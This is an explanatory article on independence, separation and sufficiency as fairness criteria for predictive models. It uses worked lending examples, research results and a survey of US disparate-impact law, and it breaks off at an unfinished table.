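# Independence, separation and sufficiency as fairness criteria in machine learning

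## What has to be measured before groups can be compared

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to predict what people will do, and they act on the predictions. Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether such models treat groups of people, such as races or sexes, as they should. Much of this work compares statistics between groups, and most of the dozens of comparisons researchers have proposed are based on three conditions. Independence holds when a model's predictions have the same distribution in every group. Separation holds when the model's error rates are the same in every group. Sufficiency holds when, among people given the same prediction, outcomes occur at the same rates in every group.

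*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), traces the three criteria to research on educational tests. Anne Cleary proposed a criterion related to sufficiency in 1966, and Richard Darlington stated versions of all three in 1971. The criteria drew wide public attention in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that among defendants rated high-risk, about the same share of each race had a new arrest. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* by Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) explains that both findings were correct because ProPublica had divided by the number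 of defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe had divided by the number rated high-risk.

### Outcome, score, decision and group

A bank deciding whom to lend to wants to know each applicant's outcome, Y, in advance, where Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if not. But it has only features such as income and credit history. A model uses these to compute a score, S, which estimates the probability that Y = 1. The bank then turns the score into a decision, D, usually with a threshold. Applicants whose scores reach the threshold get a loan (D = 1), and the rest do not (D = 0). "Prediction" covers both the score and the decision.

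The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank g and a failed loan loses it l. Lending to a person who repays with probability p brings in pg − (1 − p)l on average, which is positive when p exceeds l/(l + g). If g and l are equal, the threshold is 1/2. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered a lender for whom a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed good one, which makes the threshold 82%.

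The same study shows how much the definition of the outcome matters. It used American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for loans at the best rates, and 18% of people with that score default by this definition. The chance of default on an individual new loan is only about 2%. Error rates calculated with one definition can therefore be very different from those calculated with the other.

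The last quantity is the group G, the sensitive attribute by which an auditor compares people. Someone has to choose it and obtain the data. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, note that the data may be missing, inferred from other information or replaced by a proxy. G need not be one of the model's features. Removing it often changes little, because many weakly related features together can reveal it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a browsing history, which may reveal a person's gender even though no single website visit does. The auditor therefore needs data on G even when the model doesn't use it.

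### One population and its rates

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups, A and B. In group A 500 people repay, and in group B 200 do. The base rate, the share of a group whose outcome is 1 (repayment), is therefore 50% in A and 20% in B. The bank lends to all 2,000 people for a trial period and records what the model would have decided, so every outcome is known. These 2,000 people are the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

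| | A: repaid (Y = 1) | A: did not repay (Y = 0) | B: repaid (Y = 1) | B: did not repay (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (D = 1) | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 160 true positives | 160 false positives |
| Not selected (D = 0) | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 40 false negatives | 640 true negatives |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

When repayment is the positive outcome, a false positive is a loan to someone who does not repay, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Many credit studies code default as the positive outcome, which swaps the two, so readers should check the coding before comparing published figures.

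Every rate is one count from this table divided by a total, and the total is where confusion starts.

| Rate | Count | Divided by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | actual positives | everyone in the group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | people selected | everyone in the group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate | true positives | actual positives | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
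| False negative rate | false negatives | actual positives | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | false positives | actual negatives | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| True negative rate | true negatives | actual negatives | 400/500 = 80% | 640/800 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives | people selected | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False discovery rate | false positives | people selected | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |
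| False omission rate | false negatives | people not selected | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| Negative predictive value | true negatives | people not selected | 400/500 = 80% | 640/680 = 94.1% |
| Overall accuracy | correct decisions | everyone in the group | 800/1,000 = 80% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

In group A, half the people repay and the model selects half, so the number of people who did not repay equals the number selected, and the false positive rate equals the false discovery rate. In group B, the 160 false positives are 20% of the people who did not repay, which is the false positive rate, and 50% of the people selected, which is the false discovery rate. Even good references mix these up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the number of people predicted positive as its denominator. An auditor who followed that definition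 would report false positive rates of 20% for group A and 50% for group B, when the actual rate is 20% in both.

Several rates come in pairs that add up to 100%, such as the true positive and false negative rates. If one member of a pair is equal across groups, so is the other.

### Independence, with and without a condition

Two quantities are statistically independent if learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. Draw one of the 2,000 applicants at random. The chance that this person repays is 700/2,000, or 35%. On learning that the person belongs to group A, one revises the figure to 50%, and for group B to 20%. Outcome and group are therefore dependent. If they were independent, one could write

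P(Y = 1 | G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = B),

where the bar means "given that". The short form is Y ⊥ G.

Conditional independence is the same idea applied inside subsets. Decision and group are dependent in the population as a whole, since the model selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. But look only at the 700 people who repaid. The model selects 80% of them in either group, so within this subset group membership carries no information about the decision. Among the 1,300 who did not repay it selects 20% in either group, and again group adds nothing. Decision and group are independent given the outcome, written D ⊥ G | Y. In general U ⊥ V | W means that

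P(U = u | V = v, W = w) = P(U = u | W = w)

for all values u, v and w that can occur together. Neither kind of independence implies the other, as the example half shows: here the conditional statement is true and the unconditional one false.

The best-known fairness conditions are all statements of this form, as Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, observe. With three quantities to arrange, the three criteria are:

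| Criterion | In symbols | For yes/no decisions, equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | D ⊥ G, or S ⊥ G | selection rate |
| Separation | D ⊥ G \| Y, or S ⊥ G \| Y | true positive rate and false positive rate |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ G \| D, or Y ⊥ G \| S | positive predictive value and false omission rate |

The bank's decisions satisfy separation. They violate independence because the selection rates are 50% and 32%, and they violate sufficiency because the positive predictive values are 80% and 50%. The criteria generally conflict when base rates differ, so this result is not peculiar to the bank's numbers. An auditor must also specify whether a test concerns the score or the decision, since a score can pass a test that decisions based on it fail.

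### The names

Barocas and colleagues established the names independence, separation and sufficiency in their textbook, and Mitchell and colleagues cited a draft of it for two of them in 2018. The names are now standard. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes most group metrics as equivalent to one of the three, and the software package *Fairmetrics* (2025) groups its measures under the three names.

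The three criteria also have older names. Independence is also called demographic parity, statistical parity and group fairness, and sometimes disparate impact, which is properly a term from American discrimination law. Separation is also called equalised odds, error rate balance and conditional procedure accuracy. Sufficiency is also called conditional use accuracy and, in the paper by Hardt and colleagues, matching conditional frequencies.

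Some terms cover only half of a criterion. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates and predictive equality means equal false positive rates, so each is part of separation. Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values, so it is part of sufficiency. Calibration within groups is slightly stronger than sufficiency because it requires that, in each group, a share s of the people scored s have outcome 1. Authors often ignore these differences. For example, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives predictive parity and calibration within groups as other names for sufficiency.

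A few conditions fit under none of the three headings. Equal overall accuracy is one, and Grazioso and colleagues give it its own heading. Another is the requirement that prediction errors have the same distribution in every group.

### What the three quantities leave out

All three criteria depend only on how often each combination of group, outcome and prediction occurs, which is called their joint distribution. For two groups and yes/no decisions, this means the eight counts in the bank's table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, and the textbook calls them observational. An outsider who obtains the eight counts can test all three criteria without knowing how the model works, which is useful because companies often keep their models secret.

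Two very different situations can produce the same counts. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two lending examples. In the first, the groups repay at different rates, and the lender holds a financial record that is related to group only through repayment. The lender can predict repayment better by adding an item that only reveals the group, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the second, wealth differs between the groups and repayment depends on wealth alone, so the best score is wealth itself and knowing the group adds nothing. Using the group-revealing item in the first example looks like profiling, while using wealth in the second does not seem directly discriminatory.

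The construction makes the two scores statistically identical. Repayment is coded as +1 and default as −1, and the two equally large groups are coded the same way. The financial record equals the outcome plus standard normal noise. With suitable repayment rates, the best score in the first example is the record plus the group's code. In the second example, wealth has the same distribution within each group as this sum, and the chance of repayment at wealth w is 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), which is also the chance of repayment at a score of w in the first example. Group, outcome and best score therefore have the same joint distribution in both examples. The score violates separation and satisfies sufficiency in both, and no other test of these three quantities could distinguish the two cases. Access to the features would hardly help either, unless the auditor were willing to make causal assumptions.

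Group statistics are seriously limited as evidence of discrimination. Unequal selection rates may come from a lender's hostility or from an inequality that existed before anyone applied, and these causes call for different remedies. Barocas and colleagues therefore warn that none of the three criteria can support a conclusive claim of fairness, and that blatantly unfair decisions can satisfy any one of them.

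Errors in the recorded outcome are a separate problem, because separation and sufficiency are calculated from Y as recorded. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for such tests, cautions that equalised odds assumes the outcome variable measures what it should. Suppose 100 of the 640 people counted as true negatives in group B actually repaid, but a clerk at the bank failed to enter their payments. Group B then has 300 real positives, of whom the model selected 160. Its true positive rate is 53%, against 80% in group A, yet the recorded data show perfect separation. The risk is acute in criminal justice, because the usual record of a crime is an arrest. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a group whose members are arrested more often for the same conduct will look more criminal in the data. Independence avoids this problem because it does not use Y.

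Outcomes are often missing for some people. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the invented population, the bank would observe repayment outcomes for only the 820 people selected, not the other 1,180. It could still compute selection rates and positive predictive values, but it would need an assumption about the people it turned away to estimate the true and false positive rates and the false omission rate.

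## Testing whether predictions are independent of group

Independence is the easiest of the three criteria to test, because the auditor only has to compare the groups' selection rates, by difference or ratio. Equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The bank's rates of 50% and 32% differ by 18 percentage points, and their ratio is 32/50 = 0.64. Fairlearn has functions for both measures, and with more than two groups they compare the highest rate with the lowest.

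The difference and the ratio between two groups' rates can give very different impressions. If a scholarship goes to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. If the auditor counts refusals instead, the rates are 98% and 99%, so the difference is still one point but the ratio is 0.99. The ratio therefore depends on which decision the auditor counts, and a published figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

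Most audits work with a sample, so the gap needs a margin of error. For selection rates p in samples of size n, the standard error of the difference is

√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B].

If the bank's 2,000 applicants were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 13.8 to 22.2 points for the difference and from 0.57 to 0.71 for the ratio. With 50 people per group, of whom the model selects 25 and 16, the difference is again 18 points, but the interval runs from −1 to 37. This sample is too small to establish that the model favours group A, let alone that it treats the groups alike.

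Chance can also make selection rates differ in a sample when the true rates are equal. If a model selects exactly half of each of two large groups, the rates in samples of 50 from each will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. The problem grows with the number of groups, because the auditor compares the highest and lowest rates. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Fairlearn recommends a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

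### Comparing whole score distributions

Equal selection rates show independence of the decision at one threshold. For the score to be independent of group, the share of people scoring at least t must be the same in every group for every t:

P(S ≥ t | G = A) = P(S ≥ t | G = B) for all t.

Suppose another model gives the bank's applicants only four different scores.

| Score | People in A | People in B | Share of A with this score or higher | Share of B with this score or higher |
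|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 300 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 300 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 300 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the bank selects 40% of each group and passes the test. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, it selects group A three times as often as group B. At 0.4, it selects group B more often. The average score is 0.42 in both groups, so comparing averages, which Fairlearn mentions as another way to think about parity for numerical predictions, would not reveal these differences either.

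The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, does reveal it. The distance here is 0.20, and it equals the largest difference in selection rates that any single threshold could produce. A distance of zero means independence at every threshold, but in samples the distance is almost never zero. With 1,000 people per group, values up to about 0.06 are compatible with identical distributions at the 5% level, and with 50 per group the limit is about 0.27. The measure weights gaps equally at all thresholds, including those nobody would use, so it is sensible to check selection rates around the likely thresholds too.

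None of these calculations uses the outcome, which is the test's main practical strength. A lender can run the test on the day the model makes its decisions, and does not need outcomes for the people it refused. The auditor still has to decide whom to count in the denominator. If a bank discourages members of group B from applying, a calculation that counts only applicants leaves them out.

### Separate thresholds for each group

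The most direct way to enforce independence is to rank each group separately and select the same share of each. To select 40% of both groups, the bank raises its threshold for A, which removes 100 of the 500 people it had selected, and lowers its threshold for B, which adds 80 people to the 320. Suppose 50 of the 100 people removed would have repaid, and 20 of the 80 added do repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
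|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 180 |
| False positives | 50 | 220 |
| False negatives | 150 | 20 |
| True negatives | 450 | 580 |
| Selection rate | 400/1,000 = 40% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 350/500 = 70% | 180/200 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 50/500 = 10% | 220/800 = 27.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 350/400 = 87.5% | 180/400 = 45% |
| False omission rate | 150/600 = 25% | 20/600 = 3.3% |

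The selection rates now match, but the error rates no longer do, as they did under the original thresholds. An applicant who would repay has a 70% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 90% chance in group B. The gap in predictive values has also widened, from 80% in group A and 50% in group B to 87.5% and 45%.

The change costs the bank money. Suppose a repaid loan earns as much as a failed loan loses. Dropping the 100 people from group A makes no difference, because 50 of them would have repaid and 50 would not. Of the 80 people added in group B, 20 repay and 60 do not, so the bank's net return falls from 300 times the profit on one repaid loan to 260 times.

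Separate thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### Careless selection and the perfect predictor

A decision-maker can satisfy independence while treating one group much worse. Barocas and colleagues describe a company that chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, hiring at the same rate in both. Suppose the bank keeps its 400 borrowers in group A, of whom 350 repay, and picks 400 people from group B at random. Since the base rate in B is 20%, about 80 of them repay. The selection rates are identical, so the test finds no difference, yet creditworthy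 people in B have only a 40% chance of a loan, against 70% in A. The bank will later see that 87.5% of its borrowers from A repaid and only about 20% of those from B, which gives group B a bad reputation that the bank's carelessness made worse.

This can happen without ill will. A model trained mostly on group A may rank members of group B hardly better than chance, and if a developer then equalises the selection rates, the result will be much the same.

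Independence also rules out a model that makes no mistakes. A perfect predictor would select the 500 people in group A who repay and the 200 in group B who repay. Its selection rates would be 50% and 20%, so it would fail the test by 30 percentage points. Any rule that equalises the rates in this population must make at least 300 errors. If the bank selects n people in each group, the number selected differs from the number who repay by |500 − n| in A and |n − 200| in B. The bank must misjudge at least that many people in each group, and the two figures always add up to at least 300. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result from earlier work that, under independence, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

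The bound does not determine how the errors are divided between the groups. If the bank selects 500 people in each group, it could make no mistakes in A but 300 loans that fail in B. If it selects 200 in each, it could make no mistakes in B but refuse loans to 300 people in A who would have repaid. The 400-and-400 rule makes 440 mistakes, 200 in A and 240 in B. This is more than 300 because its score is also imperfect.

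This objection is strong when the outcome is recorded accurately and is uncontroversial, such as whether a patient has a disease. But someone who thinks the recorded base rates are wrong, or result from injustice, has little reason to want a model that reproduces them exactly.

### Removing group information from the model's features

Separate thresholds correct decisions after the model has produced its scores. An alternative is to keep group information out of the score. Many models convert their inputs into a representation, a list of numbers from which a final step computes the score. Representation invariance means that this list has the same distribution in every group. Any score computed from the list alone then also has the same distribution in every group, because further calculation cannot restore the missing group information. Independence therefore holds at every threshold, and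 the model does not need group membership as an input when it makes a prediction. One way to pursue invariance is to train a second model to predict the group from the representation and to penalise the first model when those predictions are correct.

Parikh and colleagues tested what happens when this works by comparing ordinary training with methods that make the representation invariant to group. They used five tabular datasets and two tasks that involve finding signs of disease in chest X-rays. In the main experiment, they widened the gap in base rates by deleting half the positive cases from the group with the lower rate or, in the X-ray data, from the women. They then trained separate classifiers to predict people's group from the representation, to check how much information about group remained.

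The table gives their averages over three training runs, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and invariance on the right. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in positive predictive values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
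| Adult (income) | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.49 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.19 → 0.28 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| X-ray: oedema | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
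| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Invariance nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates on every task. On the Dutch census data, however, it also increased the gap in error rates from almost zero to 0.31, so removing group information can create a new bias. The reason is the same as in the 400-and-400 rule. When more people in one group are positive and the model must still give both groups the same scores, it has to miss more positives in that group, select more negatives in the other, or both.

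The gap in error rates grew on four tasks but shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, while the gap in predictive values grew on all seven. When base rates differ, an informative model cannot combine exact independence with equal error rates, but its error-rate gap can still be smaller than the one under ordinary training. Invariance was also only approximate, especially for the X-rays, where the classifiers could still recover the group with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98.

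Parikh and colleagues also found that invariance depends on the population. They trained a model on data with equal base rates, where the gap in selection rates between groups was 0.02. When they tested it on data from which they had removed 75% of the positives in one group, the gap rose to 0.19. An audit of independence is therefore out of date once the base rates change.

They recommend avoiding this kind of invariance unless the groups' base rates are nearly equal. They prefer to match the groups' representations among people with the same outcome, which aims at separation instead. In the main experiment, this reduced the gap in error rates on six of the seven tasks and lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03. The exception was Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 cases. Being able to recover group from a representation is also poor evidence of unfairness, because symptoms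 and other useful features often differ between groups.

### Conditioning on a legitimate factor

A difference in selection rates sometimes has an explanation that most people would accept. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six a bias against men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

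Conditional demographic parity allows for this by requiring equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate factor L, such as the department they applied to. In symbols it is D ⊥ G | L. The bank's original selection rates of 50% and 32% could arise in the same way if it offers two kinds of loan:

| | A: applied | A: selected | B: applied | B: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loan | 800 | 480 (60%) | 440 | 264 (60%) |
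| Unsecured loan | 200 | 20 (10%) | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| All loans | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 320 (32%) |

The overall gap is 18 points, but within each type of loan it is zero. Whether this clears the bank depends on why fewer people in group B applied for secured loans. If people in group B own less property because lenders refused their parents mortgages, an auditor may well decide that the type of loan is not a legitimate factor.

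Some choices of L make the test uninformative. If a model does not use group and always gives the same decision to people with the same features, it will pass whenever L includes all those features, because everyone with the same L gets the same decision. It passes even if its decisions differ between the groups overall. Each factor added to L also divides the data into smaller cells. An auditor who tests 85 even-handed departments at the 5% level should expect about four false alarms.

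### The four-fifths rule and American law

The legal rule closest to this test is the four-fifths rule in American employment law. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as initial evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer who hired at the bank's original rates would fail it with a ratio of 0.64. An employer who used the 400-and-400 rule would pass, and so would the employer who chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other.

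The ratio alone is a crude statistical test because it ignores sample size. Hiring 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another gives a ratio of 0.6, which fails, although chance could easily explain the difference. Hiring 500 of 1,000 and 420 of 1,000 gives 0.84, which passes, although chance is a very unlikely explanation. Software developers still often treat 80% as a general standard of fairness. Fairlearn calls this a misuse and argues that the figure is not valid outside American employment law, where it is only one of several statistics that can open a case.

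The law behind the rule is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers practices that are neutral in form but disadvantage one group more than others, known as disparate impact. The employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to job performance. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

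A claim that goes to trial now has three steps. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A failed test of independence is therefore relevant only to the first step. The second step somewhat resembles conditional parity, since it concerns whether a legitimate factor accounts for the gap.

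Federal agencies turned against this body of law in 2026. The most important document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. One of its examples is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white candidates outperformed the others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable.

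The opinion makes disparate-impact claims much harder to win, though it does not reject disparate impact altogether. Employers would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Complainants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. Statistics on selection rates would remain admissible as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Justice Department says the opinion helps carry out Executive Order 14281, President Trump's order against disparate-impact liability.

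An opinion of this kind cannot repeal a statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or abolish private claims or claims under state law. Courts can still read the statute differently.

The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January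 2027, and left other agencies to apply the guidelines as they saw fit. Even on that schedule, the four-fifths rule would formally remain in the commission's regulations at the end of 2026, although the Justice Department considers those regulations void.

Enforcement has weakened in other areas too. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports that in August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, cut back its use of disparate impact. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* adds that the agency believes such cases exceed its authority. On 28 October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.

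In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers give the racial and sexual composition of their workforces. The reports count employees rather than applicants, so outsiders can't calculate selection rates from them, but they can use them to decide which employers' hiring to examine more closely.

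## Testing whether error rates are equal across groups

To test yes/no decisions for separation, or equalised odds, the auditor checks whether the true positive rate and the false positive rate each match across groups. Separation compares only people with the same outcome, so a perfect predictor always passes, even when base rates differ between groups and it therefore fails the test of independence.

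The bank's original decisions pass the test because both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Their positive predictive values differ, at 80% for group A and 50% for group B, because their base rates differ. Group B has four people who will not repay for every one who will, so the same false positive rate produces far more bad loans for each good one than in group A.

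A common summary of the test is the gap between the groups' true positive rates or the gap between their false positive rates, whichever is larger. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses this measure. The larger gap is zero for the 80/20 rule and 20 percentage points for the 400-and-400 rule, under which the true positive rates are 70% and 90%.

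Estimating error rates takes more data than estimating selection rates because each error rate is calculated from only part of a group. If the 2,000 applicants were a random sample, the standard error would be 3.3 points for the difference in true positive rates and 2.3 points for the difference in false positive rates. With 50 people per group, only 10 in group B would repay, and the standard error for the difference in true positive rates would be 15 points. Tomar leaves out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. This limit is lenient, since a group of 25 with a 20% base rate has about five actual positives.

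### ROC curves for scores

Each threshold on a score gives a pair of error rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. When the threshold is above every score, the model selects nobody and the curve is at (0%, 0%). As the threshold falls, the curve climbs to the right until it reaches (100%, 100%), where the model selects everyone.

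To test a score, the auditor draws one ROC curve per group. Separation requires the curves to coincide and each threshold to correspond to the same point in every group. Suppose a score satisfies separation, and a developer then adds 0.1 to the score of everyone in group A. The order of people within group A stays the same, so its curve does too. But a threshold of 0.6 now selects everyone in A whose original score was at least 0.5, and the groups' error rates differ. Hardt and colleagues describe such curves as matching but not identical. Using a higher threshold for A fixes the problem.

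The same example shows why equal AUROCs are weak evidence of separation. The developer's change leaves each group's AUROC unchanged. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, note that comparing AUROCs by group does not measure how the positives in one group rank against the negatives in another. They therefore also calculate the probability that a random positive from one group outranks a random negative from the others. In the example, this probability rises for group A and falls for group B.

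### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity, the half of separation that requires equal true positive rates, suits cases where an outcome of 1 is a qualification, such as repaying a loan. It gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group, and sets no requirement for those who would not. If an outcome of 1 is bad, such as reoffending, the people with a claim to good treatment are those with an outcome of 0, so the equivalent requirement is equal false positive rates.

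A developer can satisfy equal opportunity by raising the false positive rate, which the criterion does not examine. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports such a case from software that warns advisers about struggling students. A positive prediction means that a student is on track. One correction brought the true positive rates of female and male students to within half a percentage point of each other, both over 99%. It also raised the share of struggling students who were classified as on track, and so never appear on advisers' dashboards, from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

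When the researchers tried to enforce the same criterion strictly by residency, every student received a prediction of 0. A rule that selects nobody has true and false positive rates of zero in every group, so it satisfies even full separation. An auditor should check the rates themselves as well as the gap between groups.

### Equalising error rates after training

Hardt and colleagues devised a method that adjusts any trained model so that its error rates are equal across groups. The developer needs records with known groups, scores and outcomes to build the correction, but only a new person's score and group to apply it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this kind of post-processing as a standard tool that researchers often use before considering other objectives.

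The method starts from each group's ROC curve. If a bank chooses randomly between two rules, its error rates fall on the straight line between their two points. By mixing thresholds, it can reach any point on or below a group's curve and above the diagonal, and can also fill in any dents in the curve. The developer finds the area that every group can reach and picks the point there with the lowest expected cost of errors. Each group then gets a rule that achieves this point, using either a single threshold or a mixture of two. With two thresholds, the bank selects everyone above both, rejects everyone below both and selects those in between with a fixed probability.

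Suppose a new model makes yes/no decisions for the bank. Its false positive rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and its true positive rate is 80% in both. The bank cannot use this model to give group A the same rates as group B. To lower A's false positive rate to 10%, the best it can do is reject a random half of the group regardless of the model's decision, which also lowers the true positive rate to 40%. The bank can give group B the same rates as group A if it keeps the model's decision for a random 6/7 of people in B, accepts another 4/35 regardless of the model and rejects the remaining 1/35.

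| Group B | From the model's decisions (6/7) | From random selection (4/35) | From random rejection (1/35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 68.6% | 11.4% | 0% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 11.4% | 0% | 20% |

The error rates are now equal, but group B is served worse and group A no better. The number of failed loans in group B rises from 80 to 160 while the number of repaid loans stays the same, so the share of B's borrowers who repay falls from 67% to 50%. If a repaid loan earns as much as a failed one loses, the bank's profit from group B falls from 80 times the profit on one repaid loan to zero. About five people in B who would have repaid lose their loans by chance, while about five others gain one. Equal opportunity would have required no change, because the true positive rates were already equal.

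Randomisation creates another kind of inequality. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that when decisions are randomised with different probabilities for each group, members of one group cannot get the probabilities offered to the other. In the example, only applicants from group B risk a random rejection, and two of them with identical applications can receive different decisions.

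Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the features and group, no rule with equal error rates has a lower expected cost than the best one derived from that score. If the score is only close to the best possible score, the extra cost is small. When an error costs at most 1, the extra cost is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between the two scores' cumulative distributions among people with the same group and outcome.

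The best rule with equal error rates can still be much worse than the original rule. Hardt and colleagues used the credit scores of 301,536 Americans in four racial groups to calculate the profits of different rules for the lender with an 82% threshold.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
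| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan when the lender used one threshold for everyone. Equal opportunity removed this difference at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the score worked worst. The scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Lending also became more cautious, so it was slightly harder to get a loan for people in every group who would not default.

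### Tests on real data

These calculations treat the error rates as known exactly. In practice, a developer estimates them from one set of records and applies the correction to other people. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how well the correction works in eight domains using ThresholdOptimizer, the Fairlearn library's version of the method. Narla trained up to three kinds of model in each domain, giving 21 combinations of model and domain. The table gives the equalised-odds gap on test data before and after the correction, where 1 is the largest possible gap.

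| Domain (groups compared) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
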